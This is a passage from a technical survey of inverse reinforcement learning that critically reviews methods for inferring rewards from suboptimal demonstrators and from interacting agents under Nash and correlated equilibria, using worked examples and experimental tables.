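where $Z$ is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of the newcomer's occupancy that falls outside it. The proof considers a reward that pays $1/|Z|$ for every pair in $Z$ and nothing elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, and the newcomer has a gap of $\alpha/|Z|$. When the motorway courier joins the town courier, $\alpha$ is 1 and $Z$ has two members, so any bound below 0.5 shrinks the set. The test is very strict in larger problems. Once earlier demonstrators have visited ten pairs, no newcomer with a bound of 0.1 can pass it, although the set may shrink anyway.

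Kim and colleagues measure how far the feasible set is from the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. Their measure is the most that the truly optimal policy, with occupancy $d^\star$, could lose under any reward in the feasible set. They give two upper bounds on it.

One theorem applies when the demonstrators are close to optimal. If the observer averages the demonstrators' occupancies into $d$ and their bounds into $\xi$, in any proportions, the mismatch is at most $\|d - d^\star\|_1 + \xi$. For a single demonstrator who does the wrong thing 1% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, the mismatch is at most 0.03. For the couriers, the limit is 1.25, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1 with rewards on this scale.

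The other theorem relies on coverage and allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal. It guarantees a mismatch of at most $\delta$ under a condition on every wrong reward $\tilde r$, meaning one under which $d^\star$ loses more than $\delta$. For each of these there must be a demonstrator $k$ and a reference reward $r'$, under which $d^\star$ is optimal, such that

- demonstrator $k$'s gap under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the bound $\xi_k$, without exceeding it, and
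- $d^\star$ outperforms demonstrator $k$ by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Under $\tilde r$, demonstrator $k$ then falls short of $d^\star$ by more than $\xi_k - \delta$, and $d^\star$ falls short of the best policy by more than $\delta$. The two gaps sum to more than $\xi_k$, so the bound rules out $\tilde r$.

This condition is much stronger than coverage in the ordinary sense. Together, the couriers demonstrate every part of the best behaviour, but the reversed reward is still feasible. The best policy loses 0.5 under that reward, so the couriers cannot satisfy the condition for any $\delta$ below 0.5.

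A small mismatch does not guarantee that the set contains only sensible goals either. Any reward can be mixed, at 10%, with 90% of a constant reward. The constant part adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the mixture ranks policies as the original did, but every gap between returns is a tenth of its former size. No gap can then exceed 0.1, so the mixture is feasible if every demonstrator has a bound of 0.1 or more. The set therefore contains a reward for every ranking of policies that a reward can produce. The theorems limit how much the best policy loses under these rewards, but a planner that maximises a diluted reward will still choose a policy that is best under the original. Eliminating the mismatch requires at least one demonstrator with a bound of zero, which means an optimal demonstrator.

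The baseline policy helps here because a diluted reward separates the demonstrators from the baseline only weakly. Kim and colleagues suggest two further restrictions:

- **Known differences:** if the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some amount, this is another linear constraint, and it excludes constant rewards.
- **A margin against untried actions:** the observer can require a margin in the first line of the linear programme for every action that nobody demonstrated. This discourages a planner from trying something merely because the data failed to rule it out, but it also works against improvements that no demonstrator found.

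### Why likelihood and ranking can fail on the same data

Maximum entropy inference adds up evidence from all the demonstrators, so enough bad ones can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, A and B, where A is better. Suppose that one demonstrator takes A 99% of the time and has a suboptimality bound of 0.01, while two others always take B and have a bound of 1. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the most likely reward is 0.71 higher for B than for A, because demonstrators took B in about two thirds of all choices. The bounds allow the reward for B to be at most about 0.01 higher. The two bad demonstrators' bounds are too loose to exclude any reward, so adding more demonstrators like them would not change the feasible set.

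The observer could weaken the bad demonstrators' influence by giving them a lower $\beta$, but a large enough number of them will still outweigh the good ones as long as their $\beta$ stays above zero. The proof covers methods that fix each $\beta$ in advance, but does not cover methods such as IRLEED, which estimate it.

The ranking example has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The observer knows only that each of the first three demonstrators outranks the last. In two of these three comparisons, the higher-ranked demonstrator almost always takes the second action, so the T-REX estimator gives that action all the reward. Suboptimality bounds avoid this mistake because the best demonstrator's bound is zero.

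This comparison is somewhat unfair to ranking because the bounds identify the best demonstrator, while the rankings omit that this demonstrator outranks the two mediocre ones. With those two comparisons added, the same estimator would give all the reward to the best action. The example therefore shows more about T-REX's dependence on which pairs the observer compares than about whether rankings contain too little information.

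### Tests on portals and tool calls

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to reach one corner and could take shortcuts through 20 portals. The simulated demonstrators knew only some of the portals and otherwise took the shortest route. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories and had a bound of 0.1. The table gives the gap of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

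| What demonstrator $k$ knows | Bounds, 1 demonstrator | Bounds, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portals 1 to $k$ | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only portal $k$ | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second row, the demonstrators are equally skilled, and the improvement comes from combining what they know. Maximum entropy inference barely benefits, because for each portal, 19 demonstrators walk past it and one uses it.

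A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The rule for choosing a reward disfavors constant rewards, so the results are still encouraging, but they do not directly show that a planner would find the portals.

The other test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems that required a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" for the others. After training, the model scored a correct chain and a chain with one wrong tool, and Kim and colleagues measured how often the correct chain scored higher. The average rate was 0.702 with the bounds and 0.323 with maximum entropy inference, while random scores would give 0.5. With the bounds, the rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

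The baseline probably explains much of this advantage. It consisted of chains with "unknown" at every step, so the demonstrations differed from it exactly where a demonstrator had used the right tool. Maximum entropy inference didn't use this comparison. The experiment therefore supports combining bounds with a baseline, but doesn't show how much the bounds contributed.

### Choosing the bounds

An observer who doesn't know the bounds has to tune them. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually, while monitoring how well the learned reward performs and how badly the data violate the constraints. Monitoring performance requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad, which observers who use inverse reinforcement learning often lack.

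The courier example shows what can go wrong. The table gives the reward the observer would choose with the always-slow driver as the baseline. The true advantage of fast driving is 0.5 in both places.

| Town courier's bound | Motorway courier's bound | Inferred advantage of speed in town | Inferred advantage of speed on motorways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 minus the advantage in town |
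| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With bounds of 0.5, the solver may put all the reward on one kind of trip. Bounds of 0.1 exclude the true reward, but they are equally wrong for both couriers, so the observer still concludes that fast driving is better everywhere. The result is worse in the last row, where an observer who mistakes the motorway courier for an optimal driver concludes that speed in town is worthless.

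The observer could not detect this from the output, because a constant reward satisfies every bound and so the feasible set is never empty, however wrong the bounds are. A minimum for each gap would exclude constant rewards. *Reward Compatibility* allows for such a minimum, but the observer would have to know it as well.

The bound must also be stated in units of reward, but the observer does not yet know the reward. In the portal grid, the rewards of 2,000 state-action pairs sum to 1, so the average reward per pair is 0.0005. An observer who knows that a courier delivers 10% fewer parcels than the best courier still has to convert that shortfall into a number on this scale.

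Even so, a bound is a weaker assumption than a behavioural model. The shopper who is careful about coffee and careless about insurance misled every observer who assumed a single $\beta$, but a sufficiently generous bound on the shopper's total loss would be correct. However, the weaker assumption leaves a larger set of possible rewards.

### When the data do not show where every action leads

The linear programme requires the observer to know the consequences of every action, including those that no demonstrator took. Kim and colleagues' language-model version enforces the first line only for recorded actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, studied fixed data sets in which the demonstrator is optimal but some actions never appear. They proved that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine the feasible set, and proposed learning two other sets instead.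 The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible in every environment consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those feasible in at least one. No method can learn tighter limits on the true feasible set from the same data.

Suppose the commuter always drives directly to the office, for a reward of 2, and nobody has recorded where the café road goes. The drive from the café to the office is worth 2, and the discount factor is 0.5. A candidate reward gives $x$ for taking the café road. Taking it is worth $x + 1$ if it leads to the café and $x$ if it runs straight to the office. The candidate is certainly feasible if $x$ is at most 1 and certainly infeasible if $x$ is above 2. If $x$ is above 1 but no more than 2, the candidate is feasible only if the road runs straight to the office.

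With limited data, the observer also has to estimate the probabilities of the recorded transitions. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, accounts for this uncertainty by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. The observer can use PIRLO to classify a reward from any other method as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

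When only the demonstrator is recorded, an observer can be certain of little. Lazzati and colleagues proved that every reward in the sub-feasible set then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. For example, a disciplined version of the gym member loses 16 by exercising and later gains 30, so the true reward gives more immediate reward for going home than for exercising. An observer who has never seen this person go home cannot certify that reward, because going home might lead to the same later gains. Recording what happens to people who do go home can rule this out. Pooling data may also help when people share an environment but want different things. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone's choices combine a few common patterns, so one person's visits can fill gaps in another's.

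### Picking one reward from the set

A planner usually needs a single reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing approaches by how optimistic their assumptions are. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and assume it is close enough. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the feasible rewards is smallest, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, minimise the average loss.

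An average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Suppose two roads lead from the café to the office. A planner who reaches the café can take the better one, so the café route has an extra chance of being good. With a discount factor of 0.5, the café road is better than the direct road for 58% of these rewards, before anyone has watched the commuter. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values and penalties that a reward produces instead of the reward itself, which gives equal weight to every policy the demonstrator might have followed.

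The return is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. Under the new weighting, the shaping terms cancel out and the centroids have simple formulas:

- **Optimal demonstrator:** 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other action in the states they visit. In states they never visit, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions.
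- **Maximum causal entropy:** $\log \pi(a|s)$.
- **Boltzmann-rational:** $\log \pi(a|s)$ minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability.

For the commuter who takes the direct road on 73% of mornings, the Boltzmann centroid gives 0 for that road and −1 for the café road.

These rewards mostly encourage the learner to repeat the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested them in a gridworld with reversed arrow controls, so that the action for moving left now moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to choose the same actions as the demonstrator in the same places. That is reasonable if the demonstrator cared about which actions they took, but wrong if they cared about where they ended up.

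Lazzati and Metelli do not derive a centroid for demonstrators with bounded suboptimality, and averaging would not help with the two couriers. For every reward that favours speed, the couriers' feasible set contains one that favours slowness equally. Averaging these rewards gives 0.25 for every action, so a planner would have no reason to drive fast anywhere.

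## Assuming a Nash equilibrium: what can and cannot be recovered from interacting agents

Bounds on suboptimality rely on a single best return, which interacting agents don't have. If driver 1 stops at the crossing while driver 2 goes, an observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium learns that driver 1 would rather stop than collide, but not what driver 1 would want if driver 2 stopped, because the observer never saw driver 2 stop.

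### Rewards that fit one observed equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi extend the feasible reward set to this situation. Suppose the agents follow a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each agent picks a single action in each state. A reward for agent $i$ is feasible exactly when some function $V^i$ of the state and some non-negative function $\zeta^i$ satisfy

$$R^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = V^i(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,\mathbf{a})\,V^i(s') + \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if everyone follows the equilibrium}\\ -\zeta^i(s,\mathbf{a}) & \text{if only agent } i \text{ deviates}\\ \text{any number} & \text{if anyone else deviates.}\end{cases}$$

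The top two cases are the same as the single-agent set, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. The formula in Freihaut and Ramponi's February 2025 version omits the bottom case. Omitting it would fix the values of rewards that their own example leaves free, so the formula here follows their definition of the set instead.

A Nash equilibrium leaves most of each agent's reward unconstrained. With three agents and five actions each, an agent's reward contains 125 numbers per state. The equilibrium constrains only five of them, the rewards for that agent's five actions when the other agents' actions are held fixed.

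Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to illustrate the problem. Two hunters each choose stag or hare, and in this version they catch something only if they choose the same animal. The observer sees both choose stag. This shows that each hunter likes this outcome at least as much as the one where he alone switches to hare, which gives one comparison per hunter. The table gives the true payoffs and two of the games that satisfy both comparisons.

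| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True game | All-stag game | Mismatch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Both stag; either mismatch |

In the all-stag game, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the true game's second equilibrium disappears. That equilibrium is also absent from the mismatch game, which has two new ones in which the hunters choose different animals.

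### How much an inferred game can cost

Freihaut and Ramponi measure the damage with the Nash imitation gap. The observer takes the joint policy $\hat\pi$ that agents learn from the inferred rewards, puts it back into the true game, and finds the most that any agent could gain there by deviating alone:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi) = \max_i\,\Big[\max_{\pi^i} V^i(\pi^i,\hat\pi^{-i}) - V^i(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

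The gap is zero exactly when $\hat\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Hunters who learn from the mismatch game may settle on one chasing a stag and the other a hare. In the true game, the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching, so the gap is 3. Two hunters who both chase hares have a gap of zero, although they earn 1 each instead of 3. The gap therefore measures whether the behaviour is stable, not how good it is. Research on multi-agent imitation learning uses a related measure, the regret gap.

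Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in longer games the gap can reach the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the observer knows the equilibrium and the environment exactly and avoids constant rewards. Their example is a stag hunt in which the agents' first joint choice sends them to a state they never leave. A mismatch then lowers their reward at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 1 per step adds up to about 100. Returns are also of this order, so observing a single equilibrium guarantees almost nothing.

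Seeing the hunters chase hares together on another day would rule out both inferred games, since neither makes that an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore define a stricter feasible set, which contains only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. However, agents often settle on one equilibrium and stay there, and computing even one is intractable in general. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use entropy regularisation to obtain a unique equilibrium.

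They also bound how much data the observer needs when it has to estimate the equilibrium and the transition probabilities. The observer may query any state and joint action to see where it leads. To keep the Nash imitation gap below $\epsilon$ with high probability, the number of queries is at most of the order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,\prod_i |\mathcal{A}^i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2},$$

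apart from logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}^i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$. The action counts multiply because the next state depends on everyone's action at once, and the algorithm samples every combination equally often. Two agents with three actions each have 9 joint actions per state, and ten such agents have 59,049.

Checking that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium would take far fewer samples. For the ten agents, only 21 joint actions per state matter: the equilibrium and the 20 possible deviations by a single agent. The observer needs the other joint actions because agents who optimise the inferred rewards may play any combination. The result is an upper bound for uniform sampling, so a more efficient scheme might need fewer samples. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that learning a Nash equilibrium also takes exponentially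 many samples in the worst case.

### Solving one single-agent problem per agent

An observer who can estimate everyone's policy can treat the agents separately. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split a game of $N$ agents into $N$ single-agent problems. They first estimate each agent's policy by copying its recorded actions. Then, for each agent, they average the transition probabilities over the others' estimated policies and infer its reward with a single-agent method. The observer never has to compute an equilibrium, and the game may have several.

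The guarantees depend on the single-agent method. Fu and colleagues assume that the policy it learns earns within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's return under every reward in some class. The observed behaviour is then an $\epsilon$-equilibrium of the inferred rewards, which means that no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone. For one-shot games, they also prove that if the $N$ demonstrators were at a $\delta$-equilibrium of the true game, agents who optimise the inferred rewards reach a $(2N\epsilon+\delta)$-equilibrium of that game. With four agents, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, no agent could gain more than 0.13 by deviating alone.

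This second guarantee doesn't extend to most Markov games, because an agent who changes policy also changes which states the others face. Errors in copying the policies increase the mismatch in returns further. If each of the $N$ agents' copied policies is off by at most $c$ in every state, the increase is at most $2r_{\max}Nc/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With two agents, $c = 0.01$ and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 4 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99 it is 400, which is more than the largest possible difference between two returns.

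Fu and colleagues nevertheless tried the method on Keep-Away, a Markov game in which one agent heads for a landmark and an adversary gets in the way. The largest regret of either player was 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random play. Copying the demonstrators gave 0.03, as did a multi-agent method that has to solve for equilibria. Fu and colleagues consider the three methods roughly equal. That is a little generous to theirs, because the agent heading for the landmark had an average return of −6.5 with it, compared with about −3.9 with the other two and −3.8 for the demonstrators.

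### When the opponents change

Splitting up the game makes each inferred reward depend only on the agent's own action, so the reward describes how the agent should respond to the opponents in the data but not to any others.

Fu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. In the demonstration, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. The method infers the following rewards.

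| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1's inferred reward | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2's inferred reward | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Drivers who optimise these rewards reproduce the demonstration, which is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. But under the inferred rewards, driver 1 enjoys swerving and driver 2 enjoys going straight, so the conflict between them is missing. A car that optimised driver 2's inferred reward would go straight even at a driver who never swerves.

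To capture what such a reward lacks, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. An inferred reward $\hat R_i$ has this property to within $\epsilon$ if, for every agent $i$ and every combination of opponents' policies $\pi_{-i}$,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i} \hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i} R_i^*(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big| < \epsilon,$$

where $R_i^*$ is the true reward and each reward function here stands for the return it gives. The idea is sensible, but the formula compares the best returns without comparing the policies that earn them. Exchange driver 1's payoffs for swerving and going straight, and the best return against every opponent stays the same while the best action is reversed. The formula also fails a reward that is exactly twice the true one, which would lead to the same behaviour.

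Fu and colleagues avoid these difficulties by letting the agent play against new opponents and recording its payoff. They simulated a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, with four bidders whose average valuations of the item ranged from 1 to 2. They inferred the reward of the bidder with the lowest average valuation, then lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1, which weakened the competition and should lead a good bidder to respond.

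| Average payoff | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| True equilibrium strategy | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, and against new opponents it did no better than copying the old bids. The version that inferred only the bidder's valuation nearly matched the true equilibrium strategy. It succeeded because the observer already knew the auction's rules, and equilibrium bids in such auctions determine the valuations. Fu and colleagues suggest that watching the same agent play against different opponents could also work, but they didn't test this.

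### Choosing payoffs that make deviations unprofitable

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, build this kind of prior knowledge into the problem. The observer knows the form of every agent's payoff function $u_i$ but not its parameters $\theta$. Given the observed joint strategy $x$, the observer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{y}\;\sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i};\theta) - u_i(x;\theta)\big].$$

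The inner maximum is the exploitability of $x$, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. It is zero exactly when $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. Goktas and colleagues describe the search as a contest between a stabiliser, which adjusts the parameters to make deviations unprofitable, and a destabiliser, which looks for profitable ones. The algorithm improves both by small gradient steps.

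In the stag hunt, what an observer can recover depends heavily on which equilibrium the agents play. Let catching a stag together be worth an unknown $\theta$ to each hunter, and let the observer know the other payoffs. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switched to hare alone would get 0 instead of $\theta$, so every non-negative $\theta$ makes the exploitability zero. The true game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability one quarter. Against such a partner, stag earns $\theta/4$ and hare earns $3/4$. A hunter who mixes must be indifferent between them, so $\theta$ must be 3.

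Recovering the true parameters therefore requires different parameters to produce different equilibria. Goktas and colleagues consider this highly restrictive and aim only for parameters that make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. This is often much easier than computing an equilibrium, since the strategies are already known and the observer only has to check deviations by one agent at a time. If each agent's payoff is smooth and concave in its own strategy, and its gain from each deviation is convex in $\theta$, the algorithm reduces exploitability to $\epsilon$ in $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps. Payoffs that are linear in the parameters satisfy the convexity condition.

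For Markov games, Goktas and colleagues assume a simulator that returns rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients. They again prove that the number of steps is polynomial, but their bound grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 1,024, so it is little guide to running times in practice.

Their first experiments used 500 random simulated markets of each kind. The observer saw the equilibrium and had to infer either the buyers' budgets alone or both their budgets and tastes. The table gives the share of markets in which the algorithm found the true parameters.

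| Buyers' preferences | Budgets unknown | Budgets and tastes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Goods are substitutes (linear) | 100% | 12% |
| A fixed share of spending on each good (Cobb–Douglas) | 100% | 99.6% |
| Goods in fixed proportions (Leontief) | 36.8% | 1% |

The failures have different causes. In the linear markets with unknown tastes, average exploitability was only 0.012, so the algorithm had mostly found parameters that explained the behaviour well but were wrong. In the Leontief markets, average exploitability was about 0.2, so the algorithm often failed to find parameters that explained the behaviour. Goktas and colleagues note that Leontief payoffs are not differentiable, which makes gradient steps unreliable.

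### When the observer sees only summaries of play

Often an observer has only samples of play, or summaries such as prices and total demand. For these cases, Goktas and colleagues look for a simulacrum, a set of parameters together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observations on average. Because the observer must now find an equilibrium as well, the easy inverse problem becomes hard again. The proof guarantees only a point that small adjustments cannot improve.

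Their measure of fit is also flawed. It averages the squared difference between an observed outcome and an independently simulated one, which penalises randomness as well as error. If the real outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a perfect model has an average squared difference of 2, while a model that always produces 0 has an average of 1 and so looks better.

Goktas and colleagues applied the approach to hourly Spanish electricity prices, modelling the market as a game between resellers who set prices and consumers who choose how much to buy. Its forecasts had half the mean squared error of those from ARIMA, a standard statistical method. This is encouraging evidence that equilibrium models can forecast, but the test period they describe starts in January 2018 and so overlaps with the final training data, which run to the end of that year. Good forecasts are also weak evidence about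 what the consumers want, as the linear markets show.

### Demonstrators who fall short of equilibrium

In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Wang and Klabjan (2018) doubt that players of Go or team sports ever find a Nash equilibrium. They assume only that the players are fairly good, and they look for a reward under which the players come close to equilibrium performance. Their method covers zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and a single reward $R$ describes both. All Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, so the observer doesn't need to know which one the players were aiming for.

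Call the two sides $f$ and $g$. Let $f^E$ and $g^E$ be the demonstrated strategies, $f^*$ and $g^*$ the Nash strategies under $R$, and $v$ the expected return of side $f$. The observer solves

$$\min_R\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[v^{f^*,\,g^E}(s;R) - v^{f^E,\,g^*}(s;R)\Big].$$

Against the demonstrated $g$, a Nash strategy for $f$ earns at least the value of the game, while the demonstrated $f$ earns at most that value against a Nash strategy for $g$. The difference between these two payoffs is therefore the sum of the two sides' shortfalls. Unlike Fu and colleagues' reduction, this calculation always involves both sides at once.

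This measure does not count mistakes that a Nash opponent does not exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, so a player who always chooses rock has no shortfall, even though an opponent who adapted could win every round. The exploitability that Goktas and colleagues minimise would count this mistake.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the reward fixed and trains each side against its strongest opponent until both are close to a Nash equilibrium, then adjusts the reward to shrink the performance gap. The demonstrations don't cover every state, so the demonstrators' actions determine only the first move of each simulated game, and the Nash strategies determine the rest. A reward of zero would close the gap completely, so Wang and Klabjan add a penalty that keeps the reward's variance near a chosen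 level.

Wang and Klabjan tested the method on a chasing game, in which two predators pursue two prey on a five-by-five grid with 390,625 possible states. The predators' reward falls as the more isolated prey gets farther from its nearest predator. To create suboptimal demonstrations, they trained near-Nash players and made each of the four take a wrong move with a fixed probability. When that probability was 20%, all four made their intended moves only 41% of the time. The table shows how much worse the learned strategies performed against Nash opponents than Nash strategies did, both for this method and for an earlier Bayesian method that treats every demonstrated action as optimal.

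| Chance of a wrong move | Predators: gap method | Predators: Bayesian | Prey: gap method | Prey: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8% | 24.1% | 4.4% | 33.5% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 6.9% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 33.0% |

The gap method barely deteriorated as the errors became more common. A second method that assumes optimality did even worse than the Bayesian one. Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild both with neural networks to handle such a large game, so the original methods may do better in smaller games than these results suggest.

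The inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.65 with the true one. This is hard to interpret because Wang and Klabjan also used a penalty that favoured rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey grows, and this average is related to the true reward. They reply that early in training, when the penalty still dominated, the prey headed for opposite corners, whereas the final strategies looked much more like a chase. This shows the demonstrations contributed something. The correlation between the average distance alone and the true reward would have shown how much.

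The wrong moves were also random and independent, which is the easiest kind of error to average out. A prey that always ran for the same corner would be a harder test. Outside zero-sum games, the stag hunters' problem would return, because the performance gap would depend on which equilibrium the observer compared the demonstrators with.

### Fixed plans and reactions to the state

In games that unfold over time, the observer must also decide what kind of strategy the agents choose. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each agent commits to a sequence of actions at the start, and no agent gains by committing to a different sequence while the others keep to theirs. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses a rule that gives an action for every state, and no agent gains in any state by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. The others' actions can still change, because one agent's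 deviation can lead to states where their rules give different actions.

The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. At the crossing, a driver gets 5 for going while the other stops, 4 if both stop, 1 for stopping while the other goes, and 0 if both go. Suppose driver 1 arrives slightly earlier, so driver 2 can react, and the observer sees driver 1 go and driver 2 stop.

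- **Open-loop:** driver 2 would have stopped anyway, so the observer infers that driver 1 prefers going alone to both stopping (5 against 4).
- **Feedback:** driver 2 would have gone if driver 1 had stopped, so the observer infers that driver 1 prefers going first to letting driver 2 go first (5 against 1).

If driver 1 stops and driver 2 goes, the true payoffs fit an open-loop equilibrium but not a feedback equilibrium, because with feedback driver 1 could have gone and relied on driver 2 to stop. An observer who assumes a feedback equilibrium would have to infer that driver 1 likes to give way, or that driver 2 would have driven on even if driver 1 had gone.

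In a simulation that Bergerson reviews, Inga and colleagues compared methods based on each assumption. Two simulated people jointly controlled a ball on a beam, and the observer inferred each person's costs by a maximum entropy method. A third method assumed that the two cooperate and reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which neither can do better without the other doing worse. When Inga and colleagues added random noise to the measured states and control inputs, the cooperative method remained accurate, but both Nash methods deteriorated once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels, the level at which the noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

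Bergerson suggests that noise may affect competing agents differently, or that it may make inference about them harder. The second explanation seems more likely, since the noise represented measurement error and not mistakes by the agents. A cooperative observer also has an easier task because it fits one combined cost function, whereas errors in a Nash observer's estimate for one person can distort its estimate for the other. Because the noise was in the measurements, the experiment is more informative about poor sensors than about poor demonstrators.

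More recent work models agents that react to one another without requiring the observer to specify their costs. In *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, Sun and Murphey (2025) study five agents who cross a shared space and avoid collisions. They first train a policy to imitate each agent as if it were alone. They then assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent's cost combines a term for interacting with the others and a penalty for departing from its solo policy. A neural network represents the interaction term, and they train it to maximize the probability of the demonstrated actions under the equilibrium. The method solves the game from the agents' current positions, so each agent's predicted actions respond to what the others have done.

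With 50 simulated demonstrations, the resulting policy kept a safer distance than the solo policy with no loss of efficiency, and it performed about as well as the program that had generated the data. That program was a game solver, so its demonstrations fit the equilibrium assumption. The inferred cost is also hard to interpret as a measure of what the agents want, because the solo policies come from recordings in which the agents were already avoiding one another, and may contain some of the avoidance that the cost should explain. Treating a minimum distance as a constraint instead of a cost would leave the same problem.

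## Assuming a correlated equilibrium or low regret

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their actions independently. A correlated equilibrium allows their actions to be correlated, as they are when two drivers at a crossing follow a traffic light and the one with a green light can infer that the other has a red one. A joint action is drawn from some distribution, and each agent sees only its own part, as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating from its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

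Let $\sigma(\mathbf{a})$ be the probability of joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and $u_i$ agent $i$'s payoff. The condition is that for every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

In a Markov game, the same inequalities apply in each state, with Q-values in place of payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, so assuming a correlated equilibrium is weaker than assuming a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need a real signal because, as Bergerson notes, they can end up in a correlated equilibrium if they keep adjusting to each other's past play.

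### The crossing with a traffic light

In the driving game from the first section, each driver gets 4 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver with a red light would gain 1 by going if the other driver stops, and lose 1 if the other goes. Together, the four inequalities require that each of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver goes be at least as likely as both stopping, and at least as likely as both going.

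Suppose the light shows red to both drivers a third of the time, green to only the first driver a third of the time, and green to only the second driver a third of the time. A driver with a green light knows that the other has a red one, and gets 5 for going instead of 4 for stopping. For a driver with a red light, the other is equally likely to have either colour, so stopping and going are both worth 2.5 and the driver gains nothing by disobeying. Each driver earns $(4+1+5)/3 = 10/3$ on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each stops half of the time.

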